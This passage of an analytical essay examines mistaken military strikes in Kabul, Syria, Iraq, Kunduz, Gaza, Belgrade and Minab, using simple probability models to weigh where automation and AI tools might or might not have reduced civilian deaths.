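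At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived there and its two occupants collected a bag from a man in the compound. The drones followed the car for the next eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an engineer for a US-based aid group, Nutrition and Education International, and he spent much of the day going to and from its office. Shortly after 11 a.m. the men unloaded bags and jugs. At about the same time a report came in that an ISIS leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul. In the afternoon the men loaded the boot with water, which analysts took for explosives.

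The *New York Times* later obtained Central Command documents that give some of the reasoning. Analysts thought a package held explosives because of its size and how carefully the men handled it. They took the car's erratic route for an attempt to avoid surveillance.

At 4:51 p.m. Ahmadi backed into his family's courtyard, about three kilometres from the airport and the closest he had come to it all day. A man walked up to the car, and the strike cell, the team directing the attack, assumed he was an accomplice. Two minutes later the missile hit. The fireball was larger than such a missile should produce, which for a while seemed to confirm that the car had carried a bomb. Investigators later decided that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caught fire.

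The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises a classified report by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general. He interviewed 29 people, including 22 who had taken part in the strike, and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. Scenario fulfilment on the USS Vincennes was a similar error, but that crew had only minutes and were in a gun battle.

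Said told reporters that he had no reason to doubt the intelligence. He thought the mistake was connecting it to a particular house and car, Janes reports. McKenzie had defended the link to the house because ISIS fired rockets from it or from nearby the next day. Both agreed that the link to the car was wrong, and the military never tracked the Corolla described in the intelligence, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. In CNA's terms, the error therefore began as a misassociation, when the military linked correct information to Ahmadi's car, and continued as a misperception for the rest of the day.

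### Why watching longer did not help

Eight hours of video gave the strike cell more ambiguous acts to interpret, when it should have given the cell time to find its mistake. In an interview carried by Yellowstone Public Radio (2022), Khan said the people watching had seen a threat in a laptop bag. She also faulted them for not reconsidering the target when the car turned into a residential street.

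A little probability theory shows how this can happen. Each observation should change the odds that a driver is a bomber by its likelihood ratio, L, which is the chance that a bomber would do the thing divided by the chance that an innocent driver would. If the observations are independent, then

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

An act that is equally common among bombers and other drivers has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change how strongly analysts suspect a driver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts put the chance that a driver is a bomber at 5 percent and then see eight such acts. Their estimate should still be 5 percent. If they treat each act as twice as common among bombers, their estimate rises to 93 percent.

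Analysts could reasonably start from the intelligence, but they were wrong to count the bags, jugs and detours as further support for it, when the intelligence was the main reason these looked suspicious. To avoid that error, they would have needed to know how often ordinary people in Kabul load jugs into a car, and how many drive white Corollas, which are extremely common. But McKenzie said limited resources had kept the military from tracking anybody else as closely as Ahmadi, so the strike cell probably had little to compare him with.

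Software might help with this. A program that had processed months of Kabul traffic data could show that hundreds of other drivers had done the same things that morning. But if its designers trained it on analysts' past judgements about which acts are suspicious, it would learn the analysts' bias too. Said recommended a simpler remedy, a "red team" whose job is to argue against the favoured interpretation. A language model could also propose innocent explanations, but neither method would show which explanation was true.

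Said warned against drawing wider conclusions from what he called a unique strike, made quickly and under a severe threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that Said's own account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole drone programme. Khan's evidence supports that argument, because at the sites the *New York Times* visited, misidentification was as frequent in strikes planned far ahead as in hurried ones. The Pentagon's files also describe how analysts took the "formation" of men on motorcycles as the sign of a coming attack, and mistook rescuers running towards a bombed building for fighters.

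### Recognising an object and judging intent

Given enough correctly labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell a truck from a bus because they look different. Hostile intent may not be visible. A bomber loading explosives and an aid worker loading water can make the same movements with the same jugs, so two identical videos may need opposite labels. Even if a program had correctly labelled every man, bag and jug that the drones filmed on Ahmadi's route, the strike cell would have learned almost nothing about whether he was dangerous.

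Khan notes that identifying an enemy is fairly simple when a fighter is shooting at friendly troops and much harder when the target is a suspected headquarters. In a war between armies, tanks and artillery make up more of the targets, so a program that recognises them reliably would prevent more mistakes than it could in Kabul.

Some apparent errors about people's intent are really errors about objects. In November 2016 a US task force received a report of an ISIS explosives factory north of Raqqa, Syria. It saw white bags in a compound and took them for ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser used in bombs. After hitting a truck, it believed it saw secondary explosions, so it got permission to bomb three buildings. A later review found no ammonium nitrate, and the "explosions" were reflections from a nearby building. Six months of images suggested that the factory was a cotton gin. One of the people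 who fled was a child. The review accepted two civilian deaths, while online reports had mentioned nine.

Good image analysis before the strike could have corrected most of those errors, since the images contained the correct information. It is less certain that this would have saved anyone. After the review, the task force still called the cotton gin a legitimate target because ISIS controlled most of Syria's cotton.

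In February 2017 US forces in West Mosul were looking for a dark, heavily armoured car bomb. An air-support coordinator found a car with apparently covered windows and identified it as the bomb, although he saw no armour. He decided a white car behind it was a second bomb. The first car was an ordinary Opel carrying a couple and their two children, who were fleeing the fighting. The strike killed all four of them and three other people. A program that checked the car against the description would have reported the missing armour, which might have made someone look again. The video also showed bystanders on the pavement, but nobody mentioned them in the messages before the strike.

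### People nobody saw

Many civilians die indoors, where no camera can see them. Khan found cases in which analysts saw "no civilian presence" while families were asleep during the Ramadan fast, sheltering from the summer heat or gathered in one house for safety. Some military assessments judged an area empty on the assumption that people leave their homes when they hear aircraft, but neighbours often crowded into the same building instead.

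In July 2016, about 200 villagers in Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, were spending every night in four houses as far as possible from the fighting. They had done so for a month, and they said drones had been overhead for weeks. A US task force mistook the houses for places where fighters were assembling and bombed them shortly before 3 a.m. It believed it had killed 85 fighters. The *New York Times* found that more than 120 villagers had died, while the military acknowledged between seven and 24 civilian deaths. The task force already thought a large crowd was there, so software that counted people entering the houses might only have confirmed this.

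Short videos make such errors more likely. Before some strikes, analysts scanned the area for as little as 11 seconds. If people in a house come outside at random, on average λ times an hour, the chance that nobody appears during t hours of watching is

P = e^(−λt)

If someone in a family goes outside once an hour on average, an 11-second scan has a 99.7 percent chance of showing nobody. That chance falls to 37 percent with an hour of watching and about 2 percent with four hours. Frightened families go out less, so the real chances of seeing them are lower. When nobody appears in those 11 seconds, a perfect detector would do no better than a tired analyst. But the detector could check hours of video that no analyst had time to watch, if a drone was there to film it.

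The collateral damage estimate can also go out of date. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that it describes a single moment, that the attack may come days or weeks later, and that no standard tool checks whether anything has changed. Even a few minutes can matter, as in Afghanistan, where some second strikes on the same target killed people who had come to help because the attackers had not properly redone the estimate. Militaries also don't use the results of real attacks to adjust their estimating models.

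A camera may miss transient civilians (people passing through the target area) even when nothing hides them, because it is pointing slightly away from them. Drone operators often zoom in on the target just before they fire and lose sight of anyone approaching. Crews in Afghanistan learnt to switch to a wider view before deciding to attack.

### Four tools and their limits

Each of Lewis and Ilachinski's four priority uses of AI turns images into a warning or a list of differences.

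| Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for transient civilians | Live video of the target and its surroundings | A warning that another person or vehicle has appeared |
| Change detection | Images used for the collateral damage estimate, and newer ones | Differences between them, such as extra vehicles beside a building |
| Alert for a swapped vehicle | Earlier and current video of the vehicle being tracked | A warning that it may no longer be the same vehicle |
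| Recognition of protective symbols | Images of the target | A warning that it may carry a red cross, red crescent or similar symbol |

An alert for transient civilians has to look well beyond the area that the weapon will damage. If R is the radius of that area, v the speed of a person or car, and t the time between the last moment when the crew can stop or divert the weapon and its impact, the program must watch out to a distance of

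d = R + v × t

If a missile endangers anyone within 20 metres and can't be diverted in its final 15 seconds, somebody walking towards the target at 1.5 metres per second could be 43 metres away when those seconds begin and still reach the danger area before it hits. A car moving at 10 metres per second could be 170 metres away. To show cars that far away in every direction, a camera with 1,920 pixels across must cover a width of 340 metres, and a person half a metre wide then takes up fewer than three pixels. Zoomed in to a width of 60 metres, the same camera shows a person 16 pixels wide but misses the car. So the alert would often need a second camera, and drones were scarce in the battles for Mosul and Raqqa.

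On a busy street, somebody is nearly always within 170 metres of the target. The program would have to predict who was heading towards it, or the crew would get so many warnings that the alert would be useless. The alert would work best in open country and on quiet roads.

Change detection needs earlier pictures to compare with new ones. Khan reports that strikes identified and carried out within minutes or hours made up the overwhelming majority of the air campaign against ISIS, and crews often judged the danger to civilians in such strikes from whatever video they had. In those cases, a program may have no earlier estimate to check. It may also flag irrelevant changes, such as shadows and parked cars. More dangerously, if the first estimate missed a family that stays indoors, the new pictures will match the old ones and may reassure the planners.

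A program checks for a swapped vehicle by comparing the vehicle's shape, colour and path before and after it is hidden by something such as a bridge or a row of trees. The program would struggle where many cars look alike from above, as white Corollas do. It also will not detect a change of driver, such as a fighter getting out and his brother driving the car home, because it checks only whether the vehicle is the same.

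Protective symbols are the easiest of these things to recognise because they are designed to be recognised. But a symbol may be worn or damaged, and coloured markings are hard to distinguish in infrared images. The tool would not protect a hospital without a symbol. An armed group may also put a symbol on a building it uses, so the crew would still have to find out what was inside.

The alert would also add little if the crew already knew it was attacking a hospital. In February 2017 the US military removed a Mosul hospital from its no-strike list because it believed that civilians had left the area and only ISIS was using the building. Analysts had seen pictures of children around it, but thought a night attack would avoid harming them. The strike killed four civilians and injured six.

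### CNA's test on the Kabul strike

Lewis and Ilachinski conclude that several AI applications might have helped prevent the Kabul deaths. Their analysis was a short thought experiment, based on press reports and written while the military was still investigating. They did not run any software on the footage.

Of the four priority tools, they apply only the alert for transient civilians, and they were probably right to leave out the others. They mention no protective symbol that a tool could have detected. The drones followed the same car all day, so a swap alert would not have gone off. Change detection would have needed an earlier picture of the courtyard, which the strike cell apparently had no reason to study until Ahmadi drove into it.

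Investigators' later findings give the alert some support. A child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, and nobody noticed. Lambert (2021), in *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, quotes Said as saying that the evidence was "100% not obvious" and that "you have to be looking for it". He found it when he had weeks to study the footage. A program can search all of every frame for people instead of concentrating on the car, and two minutes would have been long enough to hold fire. But Central Command described only a few partly hidden forms that were visible briefly, so a detector could easily have missed them or reported them as uncertain. The strike cell could clearly see the man who walked up to the car, but took him for an accomplice.

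Lewis and Ilachinski also suggest an automatic pause when the software detects a risk to civilians. A commander might well have overridden the pause because the suspected bomb was three kilometres from the airport.

They also propose a more ambitious program that would keep track of normal civilian life in an area. Militaries note when a suspect visits places connected with the enemy, but have no equivalent process for visits that suggest he is harmless. Lewis and Ilachinski think such a tool could have picked up signs that Ahmadi's car was being used for aid work. It is the only one of their proposals that might have corrected the original mistake and saved everyone, but its data would have had to show that one of the buildings Ahmadi visited was an aid group's office. The US Agency for International Development had a record of the group, but McKenzie's remark that "we now know" what was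 in the building suggests that the strike cell did not know at the time. The program would have needed that record before the drones took off, and better video would not have supplied it.

The thought experiment also benefits from hindsight. A fair trial would run the tools on many recordings without telling the operators which attacks had gone wrong, and would count false alarms as well as civilians found.

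### What an accuracy figure would mean

Testers usually measure the recall and precision of software that finds people in aerial video. Recall is the share of people in the test images that the software finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are people. The testers label only the people they can see, so they don't label a family under a roof, and missing that family doesn't lower the software's recall. A detector could therefore have 99 percent recall and still miss most of the civilians in a neighbourhood on a hot afternoon if most of them are indoors.

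Accuracy at recognising equipment is even weaker evidence that a system can tell civilians from fighters. Lewis and Ilachinski cite a reported accuracy of 92 percent for Chinese software that identifies US military aircraft on runways. Aircraft have distinctive shapes, and few other things on a runway resemble them. A fighter without a uniform has no distinctive shape and may be dressed like the people around him.

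Even a program with a very good accuracy score could flag more civilians than fighters in a city. In a district with 10,000 adults, 100 of them fighters, a program that correctly classified 95 percent of each group, which is a generous assumption, would flag 95 fighters and 495 civilians as fighters. Civilians would make up 84 percent of the people flagged, compared with 5 percent in a place where half the people are fighters. A commander therefore can't judge how far to trust the program from its accuracy alone, because that also depends on the share of fighters in the area.

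Such a program's accuracy would also be hard to measure reliably. Testers need recordings in which they know for certain who everyone was, and strike records often can't provide that. The official account of Tokhar counted as fighters dozens of people whom reporters later listed by name as villagers. A program trained on that account could get a high score by repeating the mistake.

### What the cameras did not record

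Automation is most likely to prevent these mistakes when the video contains evidence that would change the decision, but people have too little time or attention to find it. Examples include the bystanders in West Mosul and children near a target whom an analyst could have spotted by looking away from the target. Software will miss some of these cases, but it isn't subject to boredom or fixation on a car, so removing much of this cause of harm seems realistic.

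On 13 January 2017, a US strike in East Mosul partly destroyed a building that the crew believed held four ISIS fighters. Three families were inside. Investigators who reviewed the video saw four adults and four children moving in the rubble after the first bomb. The strike team had reported no civilians and hit the building again. The official assessment accepts eight civilian deaths. It describes the people as clearly visible in the video, but also says the drone's angle obscured the team's view. An alert could have stopped the second bomb if the people were visible on the team's screens, but if they appeared only from another angle, the alert would have needed that other video too.

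Automation would reduce harm to civilians who enter the target area late, because it could give crews more warning, but somebody will still step out of a doorway when the missile is two seconds away. Longer watching would help protect people who stay indoors, but it needs more aircraft as well as better software. Misreadings of intent like those in Kabul and Uruzgan would mostly remain, because the crews there had plenty of video but no reliable way to learn who they were watching.

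Ahmadi's employer knew why he was carrying water, and the people of Tokhar knew where they slept. The US military had few troops on the ground, so it had little chance of learning these facts from them.

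## Messages that do not arrive or are misunderstood

The US military had information that would have stopped its October 2015 attack on the MSF hospital in Kunduz. The hospital was correctly entered on the no-strike list, but the crew that fired never saw the entry. Automation could easily prevent some failures like this, because computers are good at copying coordinates and comparing them with a list.

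### Six breaks at Kunduz

By 3 October a US Special Forces team had been fighting in Kunduz for nearly five days and nights. That night, Afghan special forces planned to clear a former intelligence headquarters, which they believed insurgents held, and asked for air support. In *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, General John Campbell (2015), then the US commander in Afghanistan, gave the first detailed official account of what followed. Five months later US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2016) released the investigation, for which officers had interviewed more than 65 witnesses.

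The gunship took off 69 minutes early to help troops who had reported contact with the enemy. The crew therefore missed its usual briefing and left without the no-strike list. The troops turned out not to need the aircraft, so it went to Kunduz instead. On the way, its electronics failed and it could no longer send video, email or electronic messages, though the crew could still talk by radio.

Near the city, the crew thought somebody had fired a missile at the aircraft, so they moved out to about eight miles from the target. The air controller with the Special Forces team gave the crew the correct coordinates of the intelligence headquarters. At that distance, however, the targeting system was inaccurate and pointed at an open field more than 300 metres from the building. The crew looked for the nearest large building and found the hospital, which roughly matched the Afghans' description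 of the target.

When the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, the system pointed at the right building. By then the crew was relying on the description and turned its weapons back to the building it had looked at first, according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. The American commander on the ground, who asked for the attack, could see neither building.

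One minute before firing, the crew told its headquarters at Bagram airfield what it was about to attack and gave the hospital's coordinates. Headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates were on it. The crew opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF began alerting US officials at about 2:19. With fighting all around Kunduz, the officials did not know at first who was attacking the hospital, and they relayed messages between levels of command for about 18 minutes.

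Campbell said the aircraft had already stopped firing when commanders understood the mistake at 2:37, but according to CENTCOM's summary, the ground commander halted the attack at about 2:38. If Campbell is right, MSF's calls did nothing to stop the attack. Meinie Nicolai, the president of MSF Belgium, said it was "incomprehensible" that nobody had called off the attack (*'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike*, 2016). MSF (Doctors Without Borders, 2016) counted 14 of its staff among the 42 dead.

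| Break | Effect of automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early take-off without the no-strike list | Removable | Software can load the current list onto every aircraft before any call comes |
| Failed data link | Possibly worsened | Software would not have repaired the link, and crews that get more of their information through a link lose more when it fails |
| Targeting system pointing at a field | Untouched | A program would have received the same inaccurate position |
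| Description matched to the wrong building | Removable | Once the aircraft was back in its orbit, a program could have warned that the weapons and the coordinates pointed at different buildings |
| Headquarters not matching the coordinates | Removable | A computer can compare one position with a whole list almost instantly |
| Calls that did not stop the attack in time | Possibly worsened | Software could have helped to find out who was firing, but an autonomous weapon out of contact could not have received an order to stop |

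### Which coordinates to check

According to Campbell, one contributing failure was that US forces had no central way of checking every planned attack against the no-strike list. A system for doing so could use a very simple rule. It would raise an alarm if

d ≤ r + e

where d is the distance from the aim point to the nearest protected site, r is the radius of the weapon's effects, and e allows for errors in the two positions.

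At Kunduz, the result would have depended on which coordinates someone entered. The Afghans' intended target was about 400 metres from the hospital. If r and e were each 50 metres (invented figures), the system would not have flagged the request. It would have raised an alarm only for the position that the crew radioed a minute before firing, where d was close to zero. A check during planning would therefore have missed the error, so the system also has to check where the weapon is pointing just before it fires. A minute is long enough to tell the crew to wait, provided the person who hears the alarm is in radio contact with them.

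A wider margin of 400 metres would have caught the error earlier, but it would also have blocked half a square kilometre of the city around each protected site. Crews supporting troops in a street battle would get so many alarms that they would soon ignore them.

A warning that the weapons were not aimed at the coordinates might not have been enough either. The crew already knew that the coordinates led to a field, and they could reasonably blame the targeting system while the aircraft was eight miles away. Once the aircraft returned, that explanation no longer held, and a warning would have been useful. But the crew could still have overridden it, especially since headquarters believed that the troops on the ground urgently needed protection.

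An autonomous weapon that followed only the coordinates would probably have hit the intelligence headquarters, because the crew's targeting system was pointing there by the time they fired. One that searched for a large building of the right shape could have chosen the hospital, as the crew did. Automation would therefore have helped only if its designers had given an exact position more weight than a rough description. They could not make that a fixed rule, because in other attacks the coordinates are wrong and the description is right.

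### The aid convoy in Gaza

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drone strikes in Gaza hit three vehicles of World Central Kitchen (WCK), a food charity, and killed seven people working for it. The Israeli military's inquiry took less than 72 hours, and IDF (2024) summarised it for the public four days after the strikes. Australia, which had lost a citizen, sent Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin to examine Israel's response. He could not compel anyone to give evidence, but he watched the unedited 90-minute drone video, without sound. His findings are in the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024).

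WCK had given the Israeli liaison office details of its route and vehicles, and photographs of its staff. The office passed the approved plan to the military's Southern Command. Southern Command's order for the operation dealt mainly with the jetty where the food arrived, and the convoy's movements were in an annex sent separately, hours later. The inquiry found that the details had not reached the brigade or the drone operator. Binskin left open whether some officers had received the annex but not read all of it. KSL's *Israeli military fires 2 senior officers* reports that Rear Admiral Daniel Hagari, the military's spokesman, blamed "internal failures" in the chain of command. The army could not say exactly where communication had broken down, according to NBC Chicago.

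On the way to the warehouse, a locally hired guard on one of the trucks fired into the air. The brigade officer directing fire thought Hamas was hijacking the convoy, so the brigade contacted the liaison office. The liaison office could not reach the convoy, so it tried WCK's contacts abroad. Eventually the charity's American headquarters exchanged WhatsApp messages with a worker who had gone ahead to the warehouse. The worker answered that the guards had "fake guns". This exchange apparently continued after the strikes.

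The brigade also misunderstood an order. Its staff had asked to attack the escort vehicles at the warehouse, and their superiors refused because the aid trucks were too close. The division commander then ordered no more strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. When the white vehicles drove away, brigade staff decided that the situation had changed and they could attack. The operators thought the aid mission had ended when the trucks entered the warehouse, as Ynetnews' *IDF admits to fatal missteps in misidentification of aid workers in Gaza* reports. One operator also believed he had seen a driver put a gun into a car, but the military later said it might have been a bag.

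WCK disputed that the strikes were a mistake. It called them a direct attack, said "everybody at the IDF" knew its movements, pointed to the logos on its vehicles' roofs and asked for an impartial international investigation. The Israeli inquiry found that the drone operators could not see the logos at night, and Binskin concluded that nobody had knowingly attacked the charity. Part of this disagreement may come from assuming that everyone in the military knew the same things. Southern Command had the plan and the liaison office knew the convoy well, but the brigade that fired apparently did not know the details.

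The inquiry reached its first findings without speaking to WCK or its security company. Its head suggested to Binskin several times that the gunmen were Hamas, though the brigade had identified them only from drone video. Binskin could not rule out that WCK had unknowingly hired guards with links to the group. British media also reported that a senior brigade-level officer involved in the strikes had signed a letter calling for restrictions on aid to Gaza. Binskin left that matter to the military's chief lawyer. If hostility to aid affected the decision, a better data link would not have removed that cause.

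### What a shared map would have changed

Binskin suggested sharing the GPS positions of aid vehicles with the Israeli military, fitting the vehicles with markers visible at night, and setting up a reliable live connection between charities and the liaison office. A shared digital map would have shown the drone operator that the white vehicles belonged to WCK, even without the annex. This might well have prevented the attack, because the brigade was certain that the vehicles belonged to Hamas.

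But a tracker identifies a vehicle, not the people inside it. It would keep transmitting after a hijacking, and the brigade thought it was seeing a hijacking. Charities would also have to trust a military with their staff's live location, and the military would have to rely on nobody having moved a tracker to another car.

Software that compared the convoy with its full approved plan could have increased the suspicion. The convoy did not follow the agreed route, and after leaving the warehouse the WCK vehicles turned south towards Rafah instead of returning to the charity's welcome centre. Binskin found that neither change influenced the strike. The inquiry discovered the different route only later, and the brigade had decided to attack before the vehicles turned south. The software would have detected both changes immediately, and an operator who already suspected Hamas could have taken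 them as confirmation.

The strikes took place in a humanitarian zone where the brigade needed the division commander's approval to fire. A much simpler program that locked the weapon until he supplied an electronic code might have done more, because brigade staff would have had to ask the commander who had just forbidden such strikes. The program would not need to recognise vehicles or interpret the word "around" in his order. It would fail only if he gave the code without looking into the request, or if the brigade could bypass it in an emergency.

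### Targets that change hands

After the stop at the warehouse, the gunmen the brigade had been watching drove north in a separate vehicle. A drone followed them for about three minutes, until they reached another building, and the brigade gave up the attack on them. It fired instead on the vehicles carrying the aid workers, which had gone west. The Jerusalem Post reports that the convoy had entered a hangar, which hid who got into which vehicle. The brigade may have transferred its suspicion of the gunmen to the aid workers, although the supposed gun in the WCK car gave it a separate reason to attack.

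The risk of such an error grows when a different person takes over the target. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which a pilot had information about a real threat but applied it to the wrong location, where there were civilians and friendly troops. The pilot attacked, causing casualties in both groups.

At Kunduz, the Afghan force passed the target to the American commander, who passed it to the air controller, who passed it to the aircrew. If each handoff preserves the right target with probability q, the chance that the last person has the right one after n handoffs is qⁿ. If q were 98 percent, a figure invented for illustration, the chance after three handoffs would be about 94 percent, so roughly one target in 17 would be wrong.

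It helps if the last person in the chain reports what he sees to the first. If this catches nine out of ten errors, the share of wrong targets in the example falls from about 6 percent to 0.6 percent, and the reduction is tenfold however many people are in between. The Afghans who knew the area might have recognised the hospital in a picture from the gunship, but the aircraft could not send one. The crew did send coordinates by voice to a headquarters, where nobody compared them with the original request.

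Software can make this comparison automatically and keep the same numbered target on everyone's screen. This would remove errors in which two people use the same words for different buildings. But a marker looks equally exact whether a soldier measured its position or guessed it. If the first person marks the wrong house, everyone will see that house as the target, and the comparison will not reveal the error.

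### Warnings that drivers misread

Civilians may also fail to understand a message. Troops in Afghanistan used laser dazzlers to tell drivers to stop, but some of the lasers were green. Lewis and Ilachinski report that drivers took the green light as a signal to proceed and that troops fired on them when they did not stop. Waving often failed too, because drivers could not see it through the dust.

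Such misunderstandings also mislead the soldier, who treats a driver's failure to stop as evidence of an attack. If 90 percent of attackers would ignore a clear warning and 10 percent of innocent drivers would miss it, an attacker is nine times as likely as an innocent driver to keep going. If the warning is a green light and 60 percent of innocent drivers keep going, the ratio falls to 1.5. A soldier who first saw a 5 percent chance that the driver was an attacker should raise it to 32 percent if the driver keeps going after the clear warning, but only to 7 percent after the green light. These percentages are invented, but they show why a bad signal is more dangerous than a useless one, since it makes innocent people look guilty.

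A robot at the checkpoint would have the same problem if it used the same lamp. It could do worse than a soldier if its designers had assumed that drivers understood the signal, because it would apply that assumption to every car. The remedy is a signal that local drivers understand. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis recommended considering how people would react to a dazzler's colour, and Lewis and Ilachinski suggest road signs, rumble strips and explaining the procedure to local people in advance.

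Automation could still improve the timing and variety of warnings. It could measure whether a car was slowing down and try a second kind of signal if the first had no effect. In one case that Lewis and Ilachinski describe, a soldier fired a warning flare at an approaching car, noticed that the air was hazy and decided he had time for another. The driver saw the second flare and stopped. A machine could follow that procedure every time and record how drivers reacted to each signal, so that somebody noticed the problem with green before many people had died.

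Removing an imperfect warning can also do harm. Forces in Afghanistan stopped using warning shots after the shots injured or killed civilians in a few incidents. Lewis and Ilachinski found that civilian harm then rose overall, because troops had lost one of their few ways to get a driver's attention.

### A link, current data and authority

After Kunduz, the US military began loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off so that crews would depend less on communications in flight. This would have made up for two of the failures that night, the hurried departure and the broken data link. But if a clinic opens or moves while the aircraft is in the air, the crew can learn of it only through a working link, and outdated entries are a danger even when the link works perfectly.

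It is probably best to carry a stored copy and update it whenever there is a connection. The screen should then show the age of the data. Otherwise a crew may take an empty space on the map to mean there is no hospital, when the map may just not have been updated for six hours.

Someone must also be able to act on the alarm. At Kunduz, the ground commander asked the aircrew to fire although he lacked the authority to direct the attack in those circumstances. CENTCOM judged that several people took inadequate steps after MSF's calls. The military has since given MSF's leaders a direct contact at its command centre in Afghanistan. Their warnings should pass through fewer people, but the officer who answers may still not know which aircraft is firing.

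One solution would be to let that officer order every aircraft near the hospital to hold fire until its crew had confirmed the target. He could see on a shared map which crews to call. Some troops under fire would lose air support for a few minutes, so commanders may be reluctant to give a duty officer this power. Without it, he could learn of an attack from the software but could not stop it.

### Calling off an attack that has begun

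A call-off protects people only if it arrives before the weapon has finished its work:

t_notice + t_relay + t_stop < t_attack

The first term is the time from the start of the attack until somebody notices the mistake. The second is the time the message takes to reach whoever controls the weapon, the third is the time needed to stop the weapon, and t_attack is the length of the attack.

The attack on the hospital at Kunduz lasted about 29 minutes, and MSF's first alert came after about 11. If the message had reached the crew in one minute and they had stopped at once, the attack would have ended about 17 minutes earlier. Campbell's account does not give the times of the deaths, so it can't be used to estimate how many lives this would have saved.

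The WCK strikes allowed much less time because they came about two minutes apart. Survivors moved from the first vehicle to the second, and then to the third. Binskin thought that the first strike had probably killed one person, the second two and the third four. Calling off the attack within two minutes of the first strike could therefore have saved six of the seven. The brigade broke its own rules by not identifying the target again before the second and third strikes. Israeli personnel told Binskin that the military learnt of its mistake from social media about an hour later.

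An attack with a single missile may last seconds. Lewis and Ilachinski found that operators who notice a passer-by late often have too little time to abort or steer the missile somewhere safer.

If the weapon is out of contact, t_relay lasts until the connection returns, which may be after the attack, so people can know about the mistake and be unable to correct it. This changes little for a missile with a short flight, but an autonomous weapon that searches an area for an hour could attack several targets after its commander has tried to recall it.

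Designers could make permission to attack expire. If the weapon needed new permission every ten minutes, it would stop within ten minutes of losing contact, or after five on average if the recall came at a random moment. But an enemy could then disable the weapon by jamming its radio, and resistance to jamming is one of the main military reasons for building autonomous weapons, so commanders would be tempted to allow long intervals. Expiry also works only if the person who renews the permission knows about the mistake. At Kunduz, an officer who had not heard of MSF's calls could have kept renewing the permission until 2:37.

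A crew that loses contact can still react to what it sees below, but this safeguard is unreliable. The investigators found that the Kunduz crew saw no hostile activity at the hospital, yet it kept firing. An autonomous weapon would lack even this safeguard unless its designers had made the absence of hostile activity a reason to stop.

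## Wrong coordinates and out-of-date records

At Kunduz the no-strike list was correct, but nobody used it in time. In other attacks, people follow records that are wrong.

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, a few hundred metres away. That July, CIA director George Tenet explained to a congressional committee how his agency had picked the wrong building. An officer had the street address of the headquarters but not its coordinates, and estimated them from house numbers on parallel streets. Soldiers use similar methods to find their way on foot, but the methods are far too imprecise for aiming bombs. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at an address it had left about three years earlier.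 The military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times (2026). Tenet admitted that the upkeep of databases had "suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin".

A much smaller slip killed American and Afghan soldiers near Kandahar on 5 December 2001. An American air controller was using a handheld GPS receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position when the battery died. The *Washington Post* reported the following March that he replaced the battery without knowing that the receiver would show its own position after a restart. He passed on those coordinates, and a B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound bomb on his own side, killing three Americans and at least five of their Afghan allies. The same kind of slip could put a bomb on a village.

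Simple software could have prevented the Afghan error. If the receiver had compared the target's position with its own, it would have found a distance of zero, and one warning on the screen would probably have been enough. Automation also helped cause the error, because the receiver replaced the number on the screen without warning. The Belgrade error was harder to catch. American officials who had served in Belgrade knew that the embassy had moved, but nobody had entered the new address, so a program that checked the aim point against the databases of 1999 would have found no embassy there.

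### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The school was on the same block as a Revolutionary Guard navy base, which US forces were attacking at about the same time. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles hit the school and that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

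Within two weeks, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible, people briefed on it told The New York Times. President Trump had at first blamed Iran. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says the US has still not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

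The Pentagon assigned the full inquiry to an officer from outside CENTCOM. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the officer submitted findings in April and that CENTCOM held on to them. A US official told him that the case needed more work because the failures went back years. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One official said the inquiry was meant to replace that review, but other sources saw no reason not to do both. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may work for organisations that share the blame.

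Iranian sources give the highest death tolls. In March, Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died, most of them children, according to The New York Times. Cohen reports that state media later gave a total of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. Outside counts are lower. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes, and Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) gives more than 150, including 120 children. In September, Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children had died, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site. The research group Airwars recorded the names and ages of the dead from public sources, and AP (2026) used its work to reconstruct the strike. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives a toll of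 more than 100 schoolchildren.

Several of these figures are minimums, so they do not all conflict. But the sources apparently disagree about who died as well as how many, because Amnesty's figures imply that at least 30 of the dead were not children, while state media count 14 adults.

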